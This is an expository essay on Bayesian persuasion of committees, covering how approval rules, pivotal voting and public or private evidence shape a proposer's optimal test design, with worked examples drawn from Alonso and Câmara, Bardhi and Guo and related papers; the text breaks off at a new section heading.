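# Persuading Committees That Must Agree: General and Individual Evidence, Pivotal Votes and Approval Rules

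## A proposer, a committee and an approval rule

Committee persuasion is a problem in the economics of information. A proposer wants a project approved whatever its merits, and he designs the evidence that a committee sees before it votes. The project goes ahead if enough members vote yes. The proposer cannot pay, threaten or overrule the members, so he can influence them only through the evidence.

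Economists call the wider field Bayesian persuasion or information design. Kamenica's (2019) survey, *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, distinguishes three ways to change what people do: altering their incentives, making an action easier for them, and giving them information. Persuasion here means the third. "Bayesian" means that the audience knows how the information was produced and draws the correct conclusions from it. Committees are a natural audience because their members often cannot investigate for themselves. In *Persuading Voters*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) mention that jurors depend on the prosecutor's questions, legislators on reports from the executive, and boards of directors on reports that the chief executive commissions.

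In *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, Bardhi and Guo (2018) consider an industry representative who needs several regulators to approve a project. Each regulator cares about a different but related aspect of the project, and a single refusal normally stops it. Their real-world example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a self-regulatory body of the US financial industry, which supplies information to the securities regulator, the consumer finance regulator and the federal deposit insurer. These agencies rely heavily on the industry's expertise. A company's research department is in a similar position when it needs other departments to back a new idea that only it can test.

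Whoever sets up such a committee can choose how many yes votes a project needs. Often they can also choose whether all members see the same evidence, and whether each member's evidence covers the whole project or only her own concern. A proposer adapts his evidence to these choices, so a rule that looks strict may protect a committee poorly.

### Commitment

Most results in the field assume commitment, meaning that the proposer chooses how the evidence will be produced before he knows the result, and cannot later change or hide it. Kamenica sets out the order of events for a single decision-maker. The proposer picks a test, and the decision-maker learns which one. The result then depends on the project's true quality and any randomness in the test. She sees the result, revises her belief and decides.

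A "test" here means any procedure whose results depend on quality, such as a clinical trial, an audit or a list of questions for an expert witness. The proposer need not know the quality himself. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, compare him to a doctor who does not know a patient's condition but can choose how accurate the diagnostic test will be.

The assumption is fairly realistic in some settings. Kamenica and Gentzkow give two examples in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the paper on which most of this work builds. Drug companies must submit trial designs to the US Food and Drug Administration before they gather any data, and American prosecutors must by law disclose material evidence that favours the accused. In Bardhi and Guo's regulatory case, the industry body commits by writing disclosure standards that apply to every later project, good or bad.

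### The best evidence for a single decision-maker

Kamenica and Gentzkow's paper opens with the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 30%. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She therefore acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if an investigation fully reveals whether the defendant is guilty.

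The prosecutor can double that figure by designing an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 1,000 defendants, that is all 300 who are guilty and 300 of the 700 who are innocent. A judge who sees that result knows that guilt and innocence are equally likely, and she convicts. She reasons correctly, yet she convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent.

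The argument extends to any project and any degree of caution. Suppose a project is good with probability p. A member gains 1 if the committee approves a good project, loses ℓ if it approves a bad one, and gets 0 if it rejects. Bardhi and Guo call ℓ her threshold of doubt. If she thinks the project good with probability μ, approval is worth μ − ℓ(1 − μ) to her, so she approves when

μ ≥ ℓ/(1 + ℓ).

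Assume that p lies below this cutoff, since otherwise she would approve with no evidence and the proposer would supply none. Let the test come out favourably for every good project and for a fraction q of the bad ones. By Bayes's rule, her belief after a favourable result is p / (p + (1 − p)q). This reaches the cutoff as long as q is no larger than p / ((1 − p)ℓ). The proposer picks the largest q that she will tolerate, and he wins approval with total probability

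p + (1 − p)q = p(1 + 1/ℓ).

No other test does better. If some good projects came out unfavourably, the proposer could redesign the test to pass them, which would win more approvals and also make her more confident in each one. If a favourable result left her strictly in favour of approval, he could pass a few more bad projects before she balked. The best test therefore never fails a good project, and it leaves her exactly indifferent when she approves. (The models let an indifferent member approve. Little hangs on this, because a proposer who passed very slightly fewer bad projects would tip her into a strict preference.)

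The ceiling also follows from a property that Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. Evidence can raise or lower a person's belief, but her average belief after seeing it must equal p, the belief she started with. If she approves only at beliefs of ℓ/(1 + ℓ) or more, the probability of approval multiplied by that cutoff cannot exceed p. Dividing by the cutoff gives the same formula.

Now take a committee of three, and a project that is good for all of them with probability 30% and bad for all of them otherwise. Their thresholds of doubt are 4, 2 and 1. If the proposer faced each of them alone, the best test for him would have these effects:

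| Threshold of doubt ℓ | Belief she needs to approve | Share of bad projects that pass | Probability of approval | Share of approvals that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (strictest member) | 80% | 10.7% | 37.5% | 20% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 21.4% | 45% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 42.9% | 60% | 50% |

The strictest member gets the most accurate evidence, because nothing less accurate would persuade her to approve. The probability of a false approval, meaning approval of a project that is bad for the members, is 7.5% when she decides, compared with 15% and 30% for the other two. Yet the proposer gets all the benefit of the evidence, and none of the three members is better off than if she had rejected every project without seeing any evidence. For the strictest member, a 30% chance of gaining 1 exactly offsets a 7.5% chance of losing 4, and the expected gains and losses also cancel out for the other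 two. A test that revealed the truth would be worth 0.3 to each member.

### When the proposer can repeat or hide tests

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this scheme still works if the proposer can investigate further after the first result, because he would not want to. After a favourable result he already has approval, and after an unfavourable one the project is certainly bad, so no honest test can get it approved. Letting him withhold the result does not change the outcome either, provided that the member knows which test he ran and he cannot fake a result. She can then treat his silence as an unfavourable result.

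Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, relax the commitment assumption much further. They split commitment into three elements: the decision-maker knows which tests took place, the proposer discloses every result, and the proposer cannot fabricate results. Their model keeps only the third. For example, a drug company runs as many trials as its circumstances allow, nobody outside knows how many, and it submits whichever results it likes. They find that a proposer who always wants approval can still do as well as under full commitment, provided he can always run at least one test.

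Their example is a product that is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer with a threshold of doubt of 3, meaning she must be 75% sure the product is good. Under full commitment, the best test passes every good product and one bad product in three, so the seller makes the sale two times in three. If the seller can instead run a hidden number of tests, with an even chance after each one that he can run another, he uses a harder test that only one bad product in five passes. He repeats it as often as he can and shows the buyer a single pass if he has one. A bad product still gets at least one pass with probability one-third. The buyer takes the hidden attempts into account, so a pass again makes her exactly 75% sure, and the seller again makes the sale two times in three.

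The finding has limits. Arieli and Stewart note that Dai, Fudenberg and Pei use a stronger notion of equilibrium in a related model and identify conditions under which the proposer falls short. And if he can invent results, the formula p(1 + 1/ℓ) gives only an upper bound on his success. Selective disclosure therefore weakens the theory less than one might expect, and much more depends on whether members can verify what they see.

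### Approval rules and pivotal votes

With several members, the outcome also depends on the approval rule, which sets the number k of yes votes, out of n members, that a project needs. Unanimity means k = n, and a supermajority rule lies between a simple majority and unanimity. A member is pivotal when her vote decides the outcome, given how the others vote. In a committee of three, she is pivotal under a two-vote rule when exactly one of her colleagues votes yes, and under unanimity only when both do.

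What a member should conclude from this depends on whether she is sincere or strategic, a distinction Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020) make in *Persuading Strategic Voters*. A sincere member votes for whatever her own evidence favours and ignores how the others behave. A strategic member takes their behaviour into account and, knowing that her vote matters only when she is pivotal, asks what would be best in those cases.

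Under unanimity, this makes a strategic member vote as if all the others had approved, though she doesn't need to know that they will. If any of them rejects, the project fails however she votes, so she only needs to consider the cases in which everyone else approves.

Sincere and strategic members can vote differently on the same evidence. Suppose that of 1,000 projects like the one above, 300 are good and 700 are bad, and that the strictest member privately receives a favourable message about all the good ones and 300 of the bad ones. On her own evidence, a project with a favourable message has a 50% chance of being good. She needs 80%, so she rejects it if she is sincere. Now suppose her two colleagues have separate evidence that leads them both to approve all 300 good projects but only 60 of those 300 bad ones. In the cases where her vote counts, 300 of the 360 projects are good, or 83%,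 so she approves if she is strategic. If her colleagues had approved everything, she would have learned nothing from their votes and would have rejected even if she were strategic.

In *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026) state the idea for any rule. When each member has her own signal about a common question and approval takes k votes, the k-th most favourable signal determines the outcome. The committee decides as the holder of that signal would after taking into account that she is pivotal. But being pivotal can also be evidence against a project. Kerman and colleagues construct messages under a two-out-of-three rule that make a member pivotal only when the project is bad.

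The proposer has to design his evidence around this reasoning. Bergemann and Morris explain why it is enough to think of each message as a recommendation. Every message leads a member to some vote in the end, so one may as well label it with that vote. The recommendations must then be ones that she wants to follow, and the inequality that guarantees this is the obedience condition. For a recommendation to approve under unanimity, Bardhi and Guo write it in a form equivalent to

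P(good for her, and everyone receives "approve") ≥ ℓ × P(bad for her, and everyone receives "approve").

The left side is what she stands to gain by obeying, and the right side is what she stands to lose. A matching condition, with the inequality reversed, applies when she alone receives "reject". If approval requires k yes votes, the relevant event is that she receives "approve" and exactly k − 1 of the others vote yes. With one member, the condition reduces to the cutoff ℓ/(1 + ℓ).

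Voting games also have uninteresting equilibria. If approval takes at least two votes and every member expects all the others to reject, no single vote can change the outcome, so universal rejection is an equilibrium however good the project is. Alonso and Câmara exclude this by requiring each member to vote for the outcome she strictly prefers. Bardhi and Guo consider only evidence that one can approximate by schemes in which each member is pivotal with positive probability. Among the remaining equilibria, researchers usually select the one the proposer likes best, so his success rate is a worst case for the committee.

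### Who sees the evidence, and what it may depend on

Evidence for a committee can differ in who sees it and in what it may depend on, two distinctions that are easy to confuse. Public evidence reaches every member, while a private message reaches only one. General evidence to a member may depend on how good the project is for every member, while individual evidence depends only on how good it is for that member.

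Either choice can go with either of the others. Suppose three financial regulators are considering a new savings product, one concerned with risk to investors, one with fair treatment of consumers and one with the safety of deposits:

| | General evidence | Individual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Public evidence** | One pilot with a single overall verdict, which all three regulators read | Three separate tests, one for each concern, with every result open to all three regulators |
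| **Private messages** | A confidential briefing for each regulator, whose verdict may reflect all three concerns | A confidential test report for each regulator, on her own concern only |

In Bardhi and Guo's model, "private" means that no regulator sees the messages sent to her colleagues. Each regulator does know how the proposer generates everyone's messages, so she can work out what her colleagues' approval would imply.

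When all the evidence is public, a member can learn nothing new about the project from her colleagues' votes, because she already has all the evidence they have. Alonso and Câmara, whose politician runs a policy experiment in full view of the voters, therefore set pivotal reasoning aside, and a sincere member and a strategic one can vote alike. With private messages the two vote differently, as in the case of the strictest member above. Bardhi and Guo show that unanimity is a special case, in which the proposer does equally well with public or private messages.

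The distinction between general and individual evidence matters most when a project can be good for one member and bad for another. In the three-member example, the project is good for everyone or for no one, so evidence about one member's concern is evidence about all of them. Even then, general evidence lets the proposer coordinate his messages, for instance by arranging that exactly two of the three members receive a favourable one. He cannot do this with individual evidence, as Bardhi and Guo define it, because each member's test result depends on her own concern and not on what happens in the other tests.

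## The case for unanimity when all members see the same evidence

When all the evidence is public, the members hold the same belief about the project, and the vote depends on how many of them will approve at that belief. The committee with thresholds of doubt 4, 2 and 1 has a project that is good with probability 30%. If one vote is enough, the proposer only has to persuade the member with threshold 1. Under a two-vote rule he must also persuade the member with threshold 2, and under unanimity he must persuade all three. In each case he runs the test he would design for the strictest member whose vote he needs, since the less strict members will also approve after a favourable result.

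| Votes needed | Probability of approval | Probability that a bad project passes | Expected payoff, threshold 1 | Expected payoff, threshold 2 | Expected payoff, threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 3/7 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 45% | 3/14 | +0.15 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 3 (unanimity) | 37.5% | 3/28 | +0.225 | +0.15 | 0 |

If the committee rejected every project, each member's payoff would be 0. All three members do best under unanimity. The proposer then has to satisfy the strictest member, so far fewer bad projects pass, and even the least cautious member benefits from a stricter standard than she would have required.

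Alonso and Câmara base their case for unanimity on this effect. In the example, each rule gives the decision to one member. They note in the *On-Line Appendix* to their paper that the same is true whenever there are only two possible states of the world, such as "good" and "bad", and all members prefer the same one. With three or more states, a proposer who does not need every vote can harm the committee more.

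### Winning over a different majority each time

A state describes how the project would turn out for every member, and a belief gives each state a probability. Let δᵢ(θ) be member i's gain from approval in state θ, negative if she loses, and let q(θ) be the probability of that state. Alonso and Câmara define the win set W_k as the set of beliefs at which at least k members approve, meaning that

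Σ_θ q(θ) δᵢ(θ) ≥ 0 for at least k members i.

Their main example has three members, three equally likely states and majority rule. In each state the project benefits one member and hurts the other two:

| | State a | State b | State c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Member A** | +1.1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Member B** | −1 | +1.1 | −1 |
| **Member C** | −1 | −1 | +1.1 |

With no evidence, each member expects (1.1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.3 from approval, so all three vote no. If a test revealed the state, the two losers would outvote the winner, and the project would still fail. But the proposer can design a test that rules out one of the two false states, chosen at random. Suppose it rules out c. States a and b are now equally likely, so A and B each expect (1.1 − 1)/2 = +0.05 and vote yes. C knows she will lose, but the other two outvote her. If the test rules out a or b instead, a different pair votes yes. The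 project therefore passes every time, and before the test each member expects to lose 0.3.

A member approves only if she gives her own winning state a probability of at least 1/2.1, or about 48%. The win set for two votes therefore consists of three small, separate regions, each around an even split between two states. The starting belief, one-third for each state, lies between these regions and is the average of the three even splits. Bayes plausibility requires only that the members' beliefs after the test average to their starting belief. The proposer can therefore guarantee a win from any starting belief that is an average of winning beliefs. These starting beliefs form the convex hull of the win set, which is the win set with its gaps filled in.

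If the starting belief lies outside even this larger set, Alonso and Câmara show that he can do best with a two-stage test. In the first stage, collective persuasion, a favourable result moves the members' belief to the edge of the filled-in set. An unfavourable result makes at least n − k + 1 members certain that the project is bad for them, which is enough to block it. After a favourable result, the second stage, targeted persuasion, splits the belief into several more specific ones, at each of which some group of k members approves. If d₊ and d₋ are the distances from the starting belief to the favourable and unfavourable beliefs, the project passes with probability d₋/(d₋ + d₊). For the committee with thresholds 4, 2 and 1 under unanimity, the belief rises 50 points to 80% or falls 30 points to zero, so the project passes with probability 30/80, or 37.5%.

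Targeted persuasion is useless under unanimity because the win set is convex. If a member approves at each of two beliefs, her expected payoff from approval is nonnegative at both. Her payoff at any weighted average of those beliefs is the same weighted average of the two payoffs, so she approves there too. Since unanimity requires every member to approve, the same is true of the whole committee.

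One might suspect that the trick depends on members who want opposite things. It doesn't. In the appendix, Alonso and Câmara consider three voters deciding on a tax-funded road project that might improve traffic greatly, moderately or not at all. All three want the project if it improves traffic and not otherwise, and all prefer a great improvement to a moderate one. They differ only in how much more they value it:

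| | No improvement | Moderate | Great |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1** | −0.5 | +0.46 | +0.53 |
| **Voter 2** | −0.5 | +0.34 | +0.68 |
| **Voter 3** | −0.5 | +0.23 | +0.85 |

Voter 1 mainly cares whether traffic improves at all, while voter 3 hopes for a great improvement. Under majority rule, the proposer designs a test with two favourable results. One leaves about a 50% chance of no improvement and splits the rest roughly four to three between moderate and great, which is just enough to persuade voters 1 and 3. The other rules out a moderate improvement and leaves about a 42% chance of a great one, which is enough to persuade voters 2 and 3. Voters 1 and 2 would have been better off with no test. The three would never disagree if they knew how much traffic would improve, so the proposer creates their disagreement by giving them only partial information.

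### Who gains under each rule

Under unanimity, the proposer's evidence harms no one, because a project passes only if every member, given everything the test has revealed, expects to gain at least as much from approval as from rejection.

Alonso and Câmara prove that when approval takes only k of n votes, with k less than n, at most k − 1 members gain compared with having no evidence. If k members strictly gained, all of them would still approve after a slightly less accurate test, and the proposer would switch to that test because it passes more projects. The other n − k + 1 members, who form a majority under simple majority rule, do no better than they would with no evidence, and they do strictly worse if the proposer's best test has to target different groups.

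The payoffs for the committee with thresholds 4, 2 and 1 match this limit. Nobody gains when one vote is enough, one member gains when two are needed, and two gain under unanimity. The strictest member still gains nothing under unanimity, but that result depends on the proposer knowing exactly what she will accept. The appendix also considers members whose willingness to approve shifts slightly after they see the result, for reasons the proposer cannot observe. If large unfavourable shifts are likely enough, he designs his test for the worst case, and every member strictly gains under unanimity.

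### Control against information

Requiring more votes gives members less control, because the project can fail when most of them want it, but it also makes the proposer supply better evidence. How a member weighs these effects depends on how well her preferences match her colleagues'.

Suppose that quality comes in many grades and that all members rank the grades in the same order. Alonso and Câmara show that any voting rule then works as if a single representative member decided, and that requiring more votes makes this member tougher. The best test for a single decision-maker passes every grade above some cutoff and fails every grade below it, because the proposer first lets through the bad projects that harm the decision-maker least. Raising k, the number of votes required, therefore raises the cutoff. A member gains from a higher cutoff as long as projects at the cutoff are bad for her,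 and loses once they are good for her. Her preferences over k are therefore single-peaked, meaning that her payoff rises up to some number of votes and then falls.

If members have single-peaked preferences and simple majority would reject the project without evidence, a majority of members will like any supermajority rule at least as much as simple majority. If the members would also make the same choices under full information, all of them prefer a higher k, up to unanimity. The grade at the cutoff must then be bad for everyone, because the proposer would have no reason to hold back a grade that all members want. Raising the cutoff can therefore only remove bad projects.

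In a related result in the appendix, a member often does best by letting someone stricter decide. Suppose voters value a road project equally but pay for it through a tax proportional to income. A richer voter pays more and so demands stronger evidence, and the voter with the median income can gain if the richer one decides. This can hold even if the richer voter would reject some projects that the median voter wants, because the proposer's test groups those projects with better ones and the richer voter approves them all without being able to tell them apart.

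### Where the case weakens

If members rank the states differently, raising k by one can make a majority of them worse off. In an example in the appendix, five members would all approve only in the same state but disagree about which of the two bad states is worse. Three of them strictly prefer a three-vote rule to a four-vote rule. To get four votes, the proposer must appeal to members on both sides of the disagreement, and he can do so with evidence that one of the three would strictly reject. Unanimity removes this problem, and a majority of members still weakly prefers unanimity to simple majority rule. In another example, six members form two camps of three that disagree so much that evidence designed for one camp never persuades anyone in the other. Any rule that requires more than three votes then has the same effect as unanimity.

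Unanimity cannot block good projects if all members would make the same choices under full information, because the proposer can always reveal the state and win approval whenever the project is good. For the committee with thresholds 4, 2 and 1, the approval rate would stay above 30% however strict the strictest member became. But one member who loses from the project in every state will stop it. Alonso and Câmara concede that, in that case, a majority that would have approved without any evidence is better off with simple majority rule.

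If the majority would have rejected without evidence, a majority still weakly prefers unanimity to simple majority, whatever the members' preferences. But unanimity can lower the members' total payoff. If a member who loses 0.1 from any approved project, good or bad, replaces the strictest member of the example, the project passes 45% of the time under a two-vote rule. The member with threshold 1 then gains 0.15, the one with threshold 2 breaks even, and the new member loses 0.045. Under unanimity, all three get zero. Two of the three therefore weakly prefer unanimity, even though it gives up a gain of 0.15 to avoid a loss of 0.045.

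Sun, Schram and Sloof (2024), in *Publicly Persuading Voters*, study voters who agree on what counts as quality but privately differ in how much of it they require. They find that full disclosure is generally not the best policy, even for a planner maximising the voters' welfare. The pivotal voter's standard can differ from the average, and the planner can sometimes correct for this by withholding information. The more votes a reform needs, the more such a planner leans towards the reform.

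Another problem arises if the members and the proposer disagree from the start about how likely each state is. The proposer then prefers to let through the kinds of bad project that he considers common and the members consider rare. According to the appendix, members who rank the states alike and would agree under full information may no longer all prefer unanimity. Other changes to the model matter less. A proposer who already knows the state gains nothing from knowing it, and the results on members' preferences over k still hold if he also cares about quality, as long as he ranks the states as the members do.

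### Why the committee cannot insist on full disclosure

The members with thresholds 4, 2 and 1 would get a total of 0.9 from full disclosure, compared with 0.375 under unanimity. They would do better to keep a two-vote rule and announce that they will reject any project whose proposer has not run a fully revealing test.

Alonso and Câmara explain why such a threat fails. Suppose the proposer ignores it and runs a test that leaves the members 70% sure the project is good. The members with thresholds 1 and 2 now strictly prefer approval, so they abandon the threat and outvote the strictest member. The proposer foresees this and never runs the more revealing test. Writing the threat into a contract would not help much, because the outvoted member would have to prove in court that the test was not informative enough.

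A voting rule is easier to enforce, since anyone can count votes, and it requires no member to act against her own interests. At 70%, the strictest member votes no because she prefers rejection, but at 80% she votes yes rather than holding out for full disclosure. Committees can rarely choose a new rule for each proposal, but they can set one for a recurring type of decision. In Alonso and Câmara's jury example, requiring more votes to convict makes prosecutors investigate more informatively if they are usually keener on conviction than jurors are.

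### A proposer who can only talk

So far the proposer has committed to a test. Suppose instead that he knows the state and can only make unverifiable claims about it, which economists call cheap talk. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, show that if a speaker wants the same outcome in every state, all the messages he uses must serve him equally well. Otherwise he would send only the most effective ones.

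For the committee with thresholds 4, 2 and 1, this rule reduces his success rate to zero under every approval rule. The members' beliefs after his messages must average 30%, so at least one message leaves them no more than 30% sure, and they reject. If one message leads to rejection, every message must.

In the example with states a, b and c, however, the proposer can guarantee approval by talk, without any commitment. If the true state is a, he can truthfully announce "not b" or "not c". Either statement wins him a majority, so he has no reason to lie, and the members can believe him. Every member expects to lose 0.3.

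In Schnakenberg's model in *Expert advice to a voting body* (2015), an informed expert who can only talk can lower every voter's expected payoff under any voting rule that allows collective preference cycles. In such a cycle, the group prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, although no individual member does. Majority rule allows these cycles, but unanimity prevents them, because if everyone prefers x to y and y to z, then everyone also prefers x to z. *Informational Lobbying and Legislative Voting* (Schnakenberg 2017) applies the idea to interest groups that tailor their messages to different winning coalitions, and finds that such lobbying leaves legislators worse off on average.

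A proposer whom nobody believes can also persuade the committee through an endorser. The appendix to *Persuading Voters* shows that he can do as well as with his best test if he can choose the endorser, show her the state privately and let her speak to the committee. The ideal endorser favours the project more than the members do but less than he does. Her message generally has to specify which coalition should vote yes, because a plain "support" would not get different majorities to form.

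This suggests a remedy that leaves the approval rule unchanged. In *The downsides of information transmission and voting* (2017), Schnakenberg compares three: restricting the expert to a simple endorsement for or against, encouraging competition between experts, and considering one dimension of the proposal at a time. None of them removes the harm completely, but simple endorsements prevent the worst manipulation while still letting useful information through. In the example with states a, b and c, simple endorsements would stop the proposer altogether, because no two winning beliefs can average to one-third for each state and he therefore needs three different statements.

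## General evidence for a unanimity committee with different concerns

Three regulators reviewing a new savings product might disagree about it even if they knew all the facts, because the product could be safe for investors and depositors but still treat consumers unfairly. Alonso and Câmara's argument for unanimity covers such committees, but their sharpest results assume that all members rank the possible states in the same order. Bardhi and Guo drop that assumption and work out which members gain from the proposer's evidence.

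### The proposer's problem

In the model, each member has her own state, either good or bad. If the project goes ahead, she gains 1 in the good state and loses her threshold of doubt ℓ in the bad state. A profile θ lists the states of all n members, so a committee of three has eight possible profiles. Everyone knows the probability f(θ) of each profile, but nobody, including the proposer, knows which one is true.

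The states can be correlated to any degree, from independent to perfectly correlated, in which case a project is good for everyone or for no one. Bardhi and Guo assume that the states are exchangeable, meaning that swapping two members' states never changes the probability of a profile. All members therefore start with the same belief p that the project is good for them, and they differ only in their thresholds. They are numbered from strictest to least strict, starting with member 1.

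The model also assumes that no member would approve without evidence. This assumption matters little if good news about one member's state is never bad news about another's. The *Supplement to "Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent"* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) shows that the proposer can then design his evidence for the reluctant members alone, and members who already favoured the project will approve whatever the reluctant members approve.

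Under general evidence, a full plan for three members gives the probability of each of the eight possible sets of recommendations in each of the eight profiles, or 64 numbers. Unanimity makes most of them irrelevant. The project passes only if everyone receives "approve", and a member who receives "approve" only needs to consider that case. The proposer can therefore choose a single number for each profile, the probability a(θ) that he recommends approval to everyone. His problem is to

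maximise Σ_θ f(θ) a(θ)

subject to 0 ≤ a(θ) ≤ 1 for every profile and, for every member i,

Σ_{θ: good for i} f(θ) a(θ) ≥ ℓᵢ Σ_{θ: bad for i} f(θ) a(θ).

The inequality is member i's obedience condition. Both it and the objective are linear in a(θ), so this is a linear programme, which a computer can solve easily. The programme leaves out the conditions for obeying "reject" because the proposer can always meet them afterwards. He only has to make sure that the project is bad for a member whenever she alone receives "reject".

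### When all members share the same concern

If the states are perfectly correlated, only two profiles can occur: good for everyone, with probability p, and bad for everyone. The proposer passes every good project, and member i's condition limits the share of bad ones that pass to p / ((1 − p)ℓᵢ), as it would if she decided alone. The strictest member's limit is the lowest, so hers is the only condition that binds. At that limit, member i's expected payoff is

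p(1 − ℓᵢ/ℓ₁).

Member 1, the strictest, gets a payoff of zero. Every other member gains, and her gain is larger the stricter member 1 is relative to her. For the committee with thresholds 4, 2 and 1 and a 30% chance of a good project, the formula gives the members payoffs of 0, 0.15 and 0.225, the same as they get from public evidence under unanimity.

### When concerns differ

With imperfect correlation, some projects are good for some members and bad for others, and the proposer must choose which of these to pass. Three features of the single-member case still hold in some form.

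Projects that are good for everyone always pass, because passing them raises the proposer's success rate and relaxes every member's condition at once.

No member ever becomes certain that an approved project is good for her. Suppose that one did. Projects that were bad for her alone would then never pass, and her obedience condition would hold with room to spare. The proposer could start passing a few of them. She would still obey, and her colleagues would become more willing to approve, since these projects are good for all of them. Nor does he ever pass every project that is bad for a particular member, because a unanimous recommendation would then leave her no more optimistic than she was at the start. (Under individual evidence, by contrast, the proposer sometimes does best by revealing the strictest member's state to her completely.)

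Bardhi and Guo prove that there is a cutoff when members are ranked by strictness. In all of the proposer's best policies, everyone at least as strict as the cutoff member has an expected payoff of zero, and only more lenient members can gain. Their proof uses the dual of the linear programme, which assigns a multiplier to each member's obedience condition, but exchanging projects also shows why the result holds.

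Suppose that under some best policy Ann gains while Beth, who is more lenient, gets zero. Approved projects must then be good for Ann more often than for Beth. So for some combination of the other members' states, the proposer passes projects that are good for Ann and bad for Beth more often than projects that are good for Beth and bad for Ann. Exchangeability makes the two kinds equally common, so he can pass slightly fewer of the first kind and equally many more of the second. His success rate and the other members' payoffs stay the same, Ann still gains, and now Beth gains too. So if Beth gets zero under every best policy, Ann must as well.

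The argument depends on exchangeability. Suppose two members have unrelated concerns. One has a threshold of 20 and starts out 95% sure that the project is good for her, while the other has a threshold of 15 and starts out only 50% sure. The proposer's main difficulty is now the more lenient member. His best policy can leave her with no gain while the stricter member gains slightly. Bardhi and Guo leave committees of this kind to future work.

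### An example with three unrelated concerns

Bardhi and Guo illustrate the remaining freedom in the proposer's choice with a committee whose thresholds are 20, 15 and 2291/229, or about 10. The states are independent, and each is good with probability 90%, just short of the 90.9% or so that even the most lenient member needs.

The proposer's highest possible success rate is about 91%. Member 1 approves only if at most 1 in 21 approved projects is bad for her, and member 2 only if at most 1 in 16 is bad for her. So at least 1 − 1/21 − 1/16 = 299/336, or about 89%, of approved projects must be good for both. Out of 100,000 projects, 81,000 are good for both, so at most 81,000 ÷ (299/336), or about 91,023, can pass. To reach this number, the proposer must pass every project that is good for both members, pass none that is bad for both, and leave both members exactly indifferent.

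Member 3 does not appear in this calculation, and her payoff depends on which of the best policies he picks. The table shows the policy that is best for her and one that leaves her with nothing.

| Project is good for | Number out of 100,000 | Passed, best policy for member 3 | Passed, worst policy for member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 72,900 | 72,900 | 72,900 |
| 1 and 2 only | 8,100 | 8,100 | 8,100 |
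| 1 and 3 only | 8,100 | 5,689 | 5,517 |
| 2 and 3 only | 8,100 | 4,334 | 4,334 |
| 1 only | 900 | 0 | 172 |
| 2 only, 3 only or none | 1,900 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **91,023** | **91,023** |

The policies differ in 172 projects. All of these are good for member 1 and bad for member 2, so neither cares which policy the proposer uses. Under the best policy for member 3, the 172 projects are good for her and her expected payoff is about 0.019. Under the worst, they are bad for her and her expected payoff is zero. Bardhi and Guo point out that the proposer may well choose a policy that doesn't harm her needlessly, but he gains nothing by doing so.

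Member 3 still benefits from her veto. If she left the committee and the proposer ignored her concern, one approved project in ten would be bad for her, and she would expect to lose about 0.09. With a veto she at least breaks even. Her seat doesn't hurt the proposer, whose success rate is 91% with or without her. In general, adding a member to a unanimity committee never helps him. Any evidence that persuades the larger group would also persuade the smaller one, because the remaining members' obedience conditions don't change when a colleague leaves.

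Unanimity protects the members only weakly here. About a fifth of the approved projects are bad for one of the members, and the three members together gain at most 0.019. If a test revealed all three states, the committee would approve only the 72,900 projects that are good for everyone, and each member would gain 0.729.

The same method shows how much members lose when they no longer share a strict colleague's concern. If the project is still good for each member of the committee with thresholds 4, 2 and 1 with probability 30%, but independently of the others, it is good for both of the two strictest members with probability 9%. The proposer's success rate is then 0.09/(1 − 1/5 − 1/3), or 19.3%, down from 37.5% when all three shared the same concern. The member with threshold 2 gains nothing, down from 0.15, and the most lenient member gains between zero and 0.064, depending on the policy,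 down from 0.225. A strict colleague makes the proposer supply better evidence about that colleague's concern, which helps the other members only as far as their own concerns overlap with it.

Full disclosure would not restore these gains. Only 2.7% of projects are good for all three members, so each would get 0.027. The most lenient member can get more than that from the proposer's evidence.

### Why public announcement changes nothing

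So far each member has seen only her own recommendation. To prove that the proposer would do just as well if he published the whole list of recommendations, Bardhi and Guo consider three cases:

- If the list recommends approval to everyone, each member learns that all her colleagues received "approve". Under unanimity she was already voting as if this were true, so her obedience condition is the same inequality as before.
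- If one member alone receives "reject", she obeys for the same reason as before. The others cannot save the project.
- If two or more members receive "reject", no single member can change the outcome, so none has a reason to depart from her recommendation.

In the last case, under one of the proposer's best policies, the members cannot be trapped into rejecting a project that all of them would like, because he would have recommended it to everyone. Private messages therefore give him no advantage over public ones. They don't put him at a disadvantage either, since he can always send everyone the same message in private.

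The argument uses unanimity in the first case, where "approve" matters to a member under only one list of recommendations. If two votes out of three were enough, a member who receives "approve" would be pivotal when exactly one of her colleagues also receives it, and that could be either colleague. She may be willing to approve when she averages over the two possibilities, but not when a published list shows her which colleague it is.

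*Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (2023) extends the result in a different direction by proving that public signals are optimal whenever the proposer's objective treats all members alike and is supermodular. Supermodularity roughly means that persuading one more member is worth more to him when he has already persuaded more of the others. Unanimity is an extreme case, because the proposer gains nothing unless he persuades every member.

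Kerman and Tenev (2024), in *Information design for weighted voting*, study members who vote on their own evidence alone, when some have more votes than others. They find that public communication is optimal if and only if at least one member has a veto. In their example, a chief executive wants shareholders to approve an acquisition that is profitable with probability one-third, and each shareholder needs to be at least 50% sure. Approval takes four votes out of seven. If one shareholder has four votes and three others have one each, the large shareholder has a veto, and the chief executive can get at most a two-thirds chance of approval, with public or private messages. If the large shareholder has only three votes and four others have one each, nobody has a veto, and private messages raise the chance to 11/12.

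### Why independent studies do not weaken the proposer

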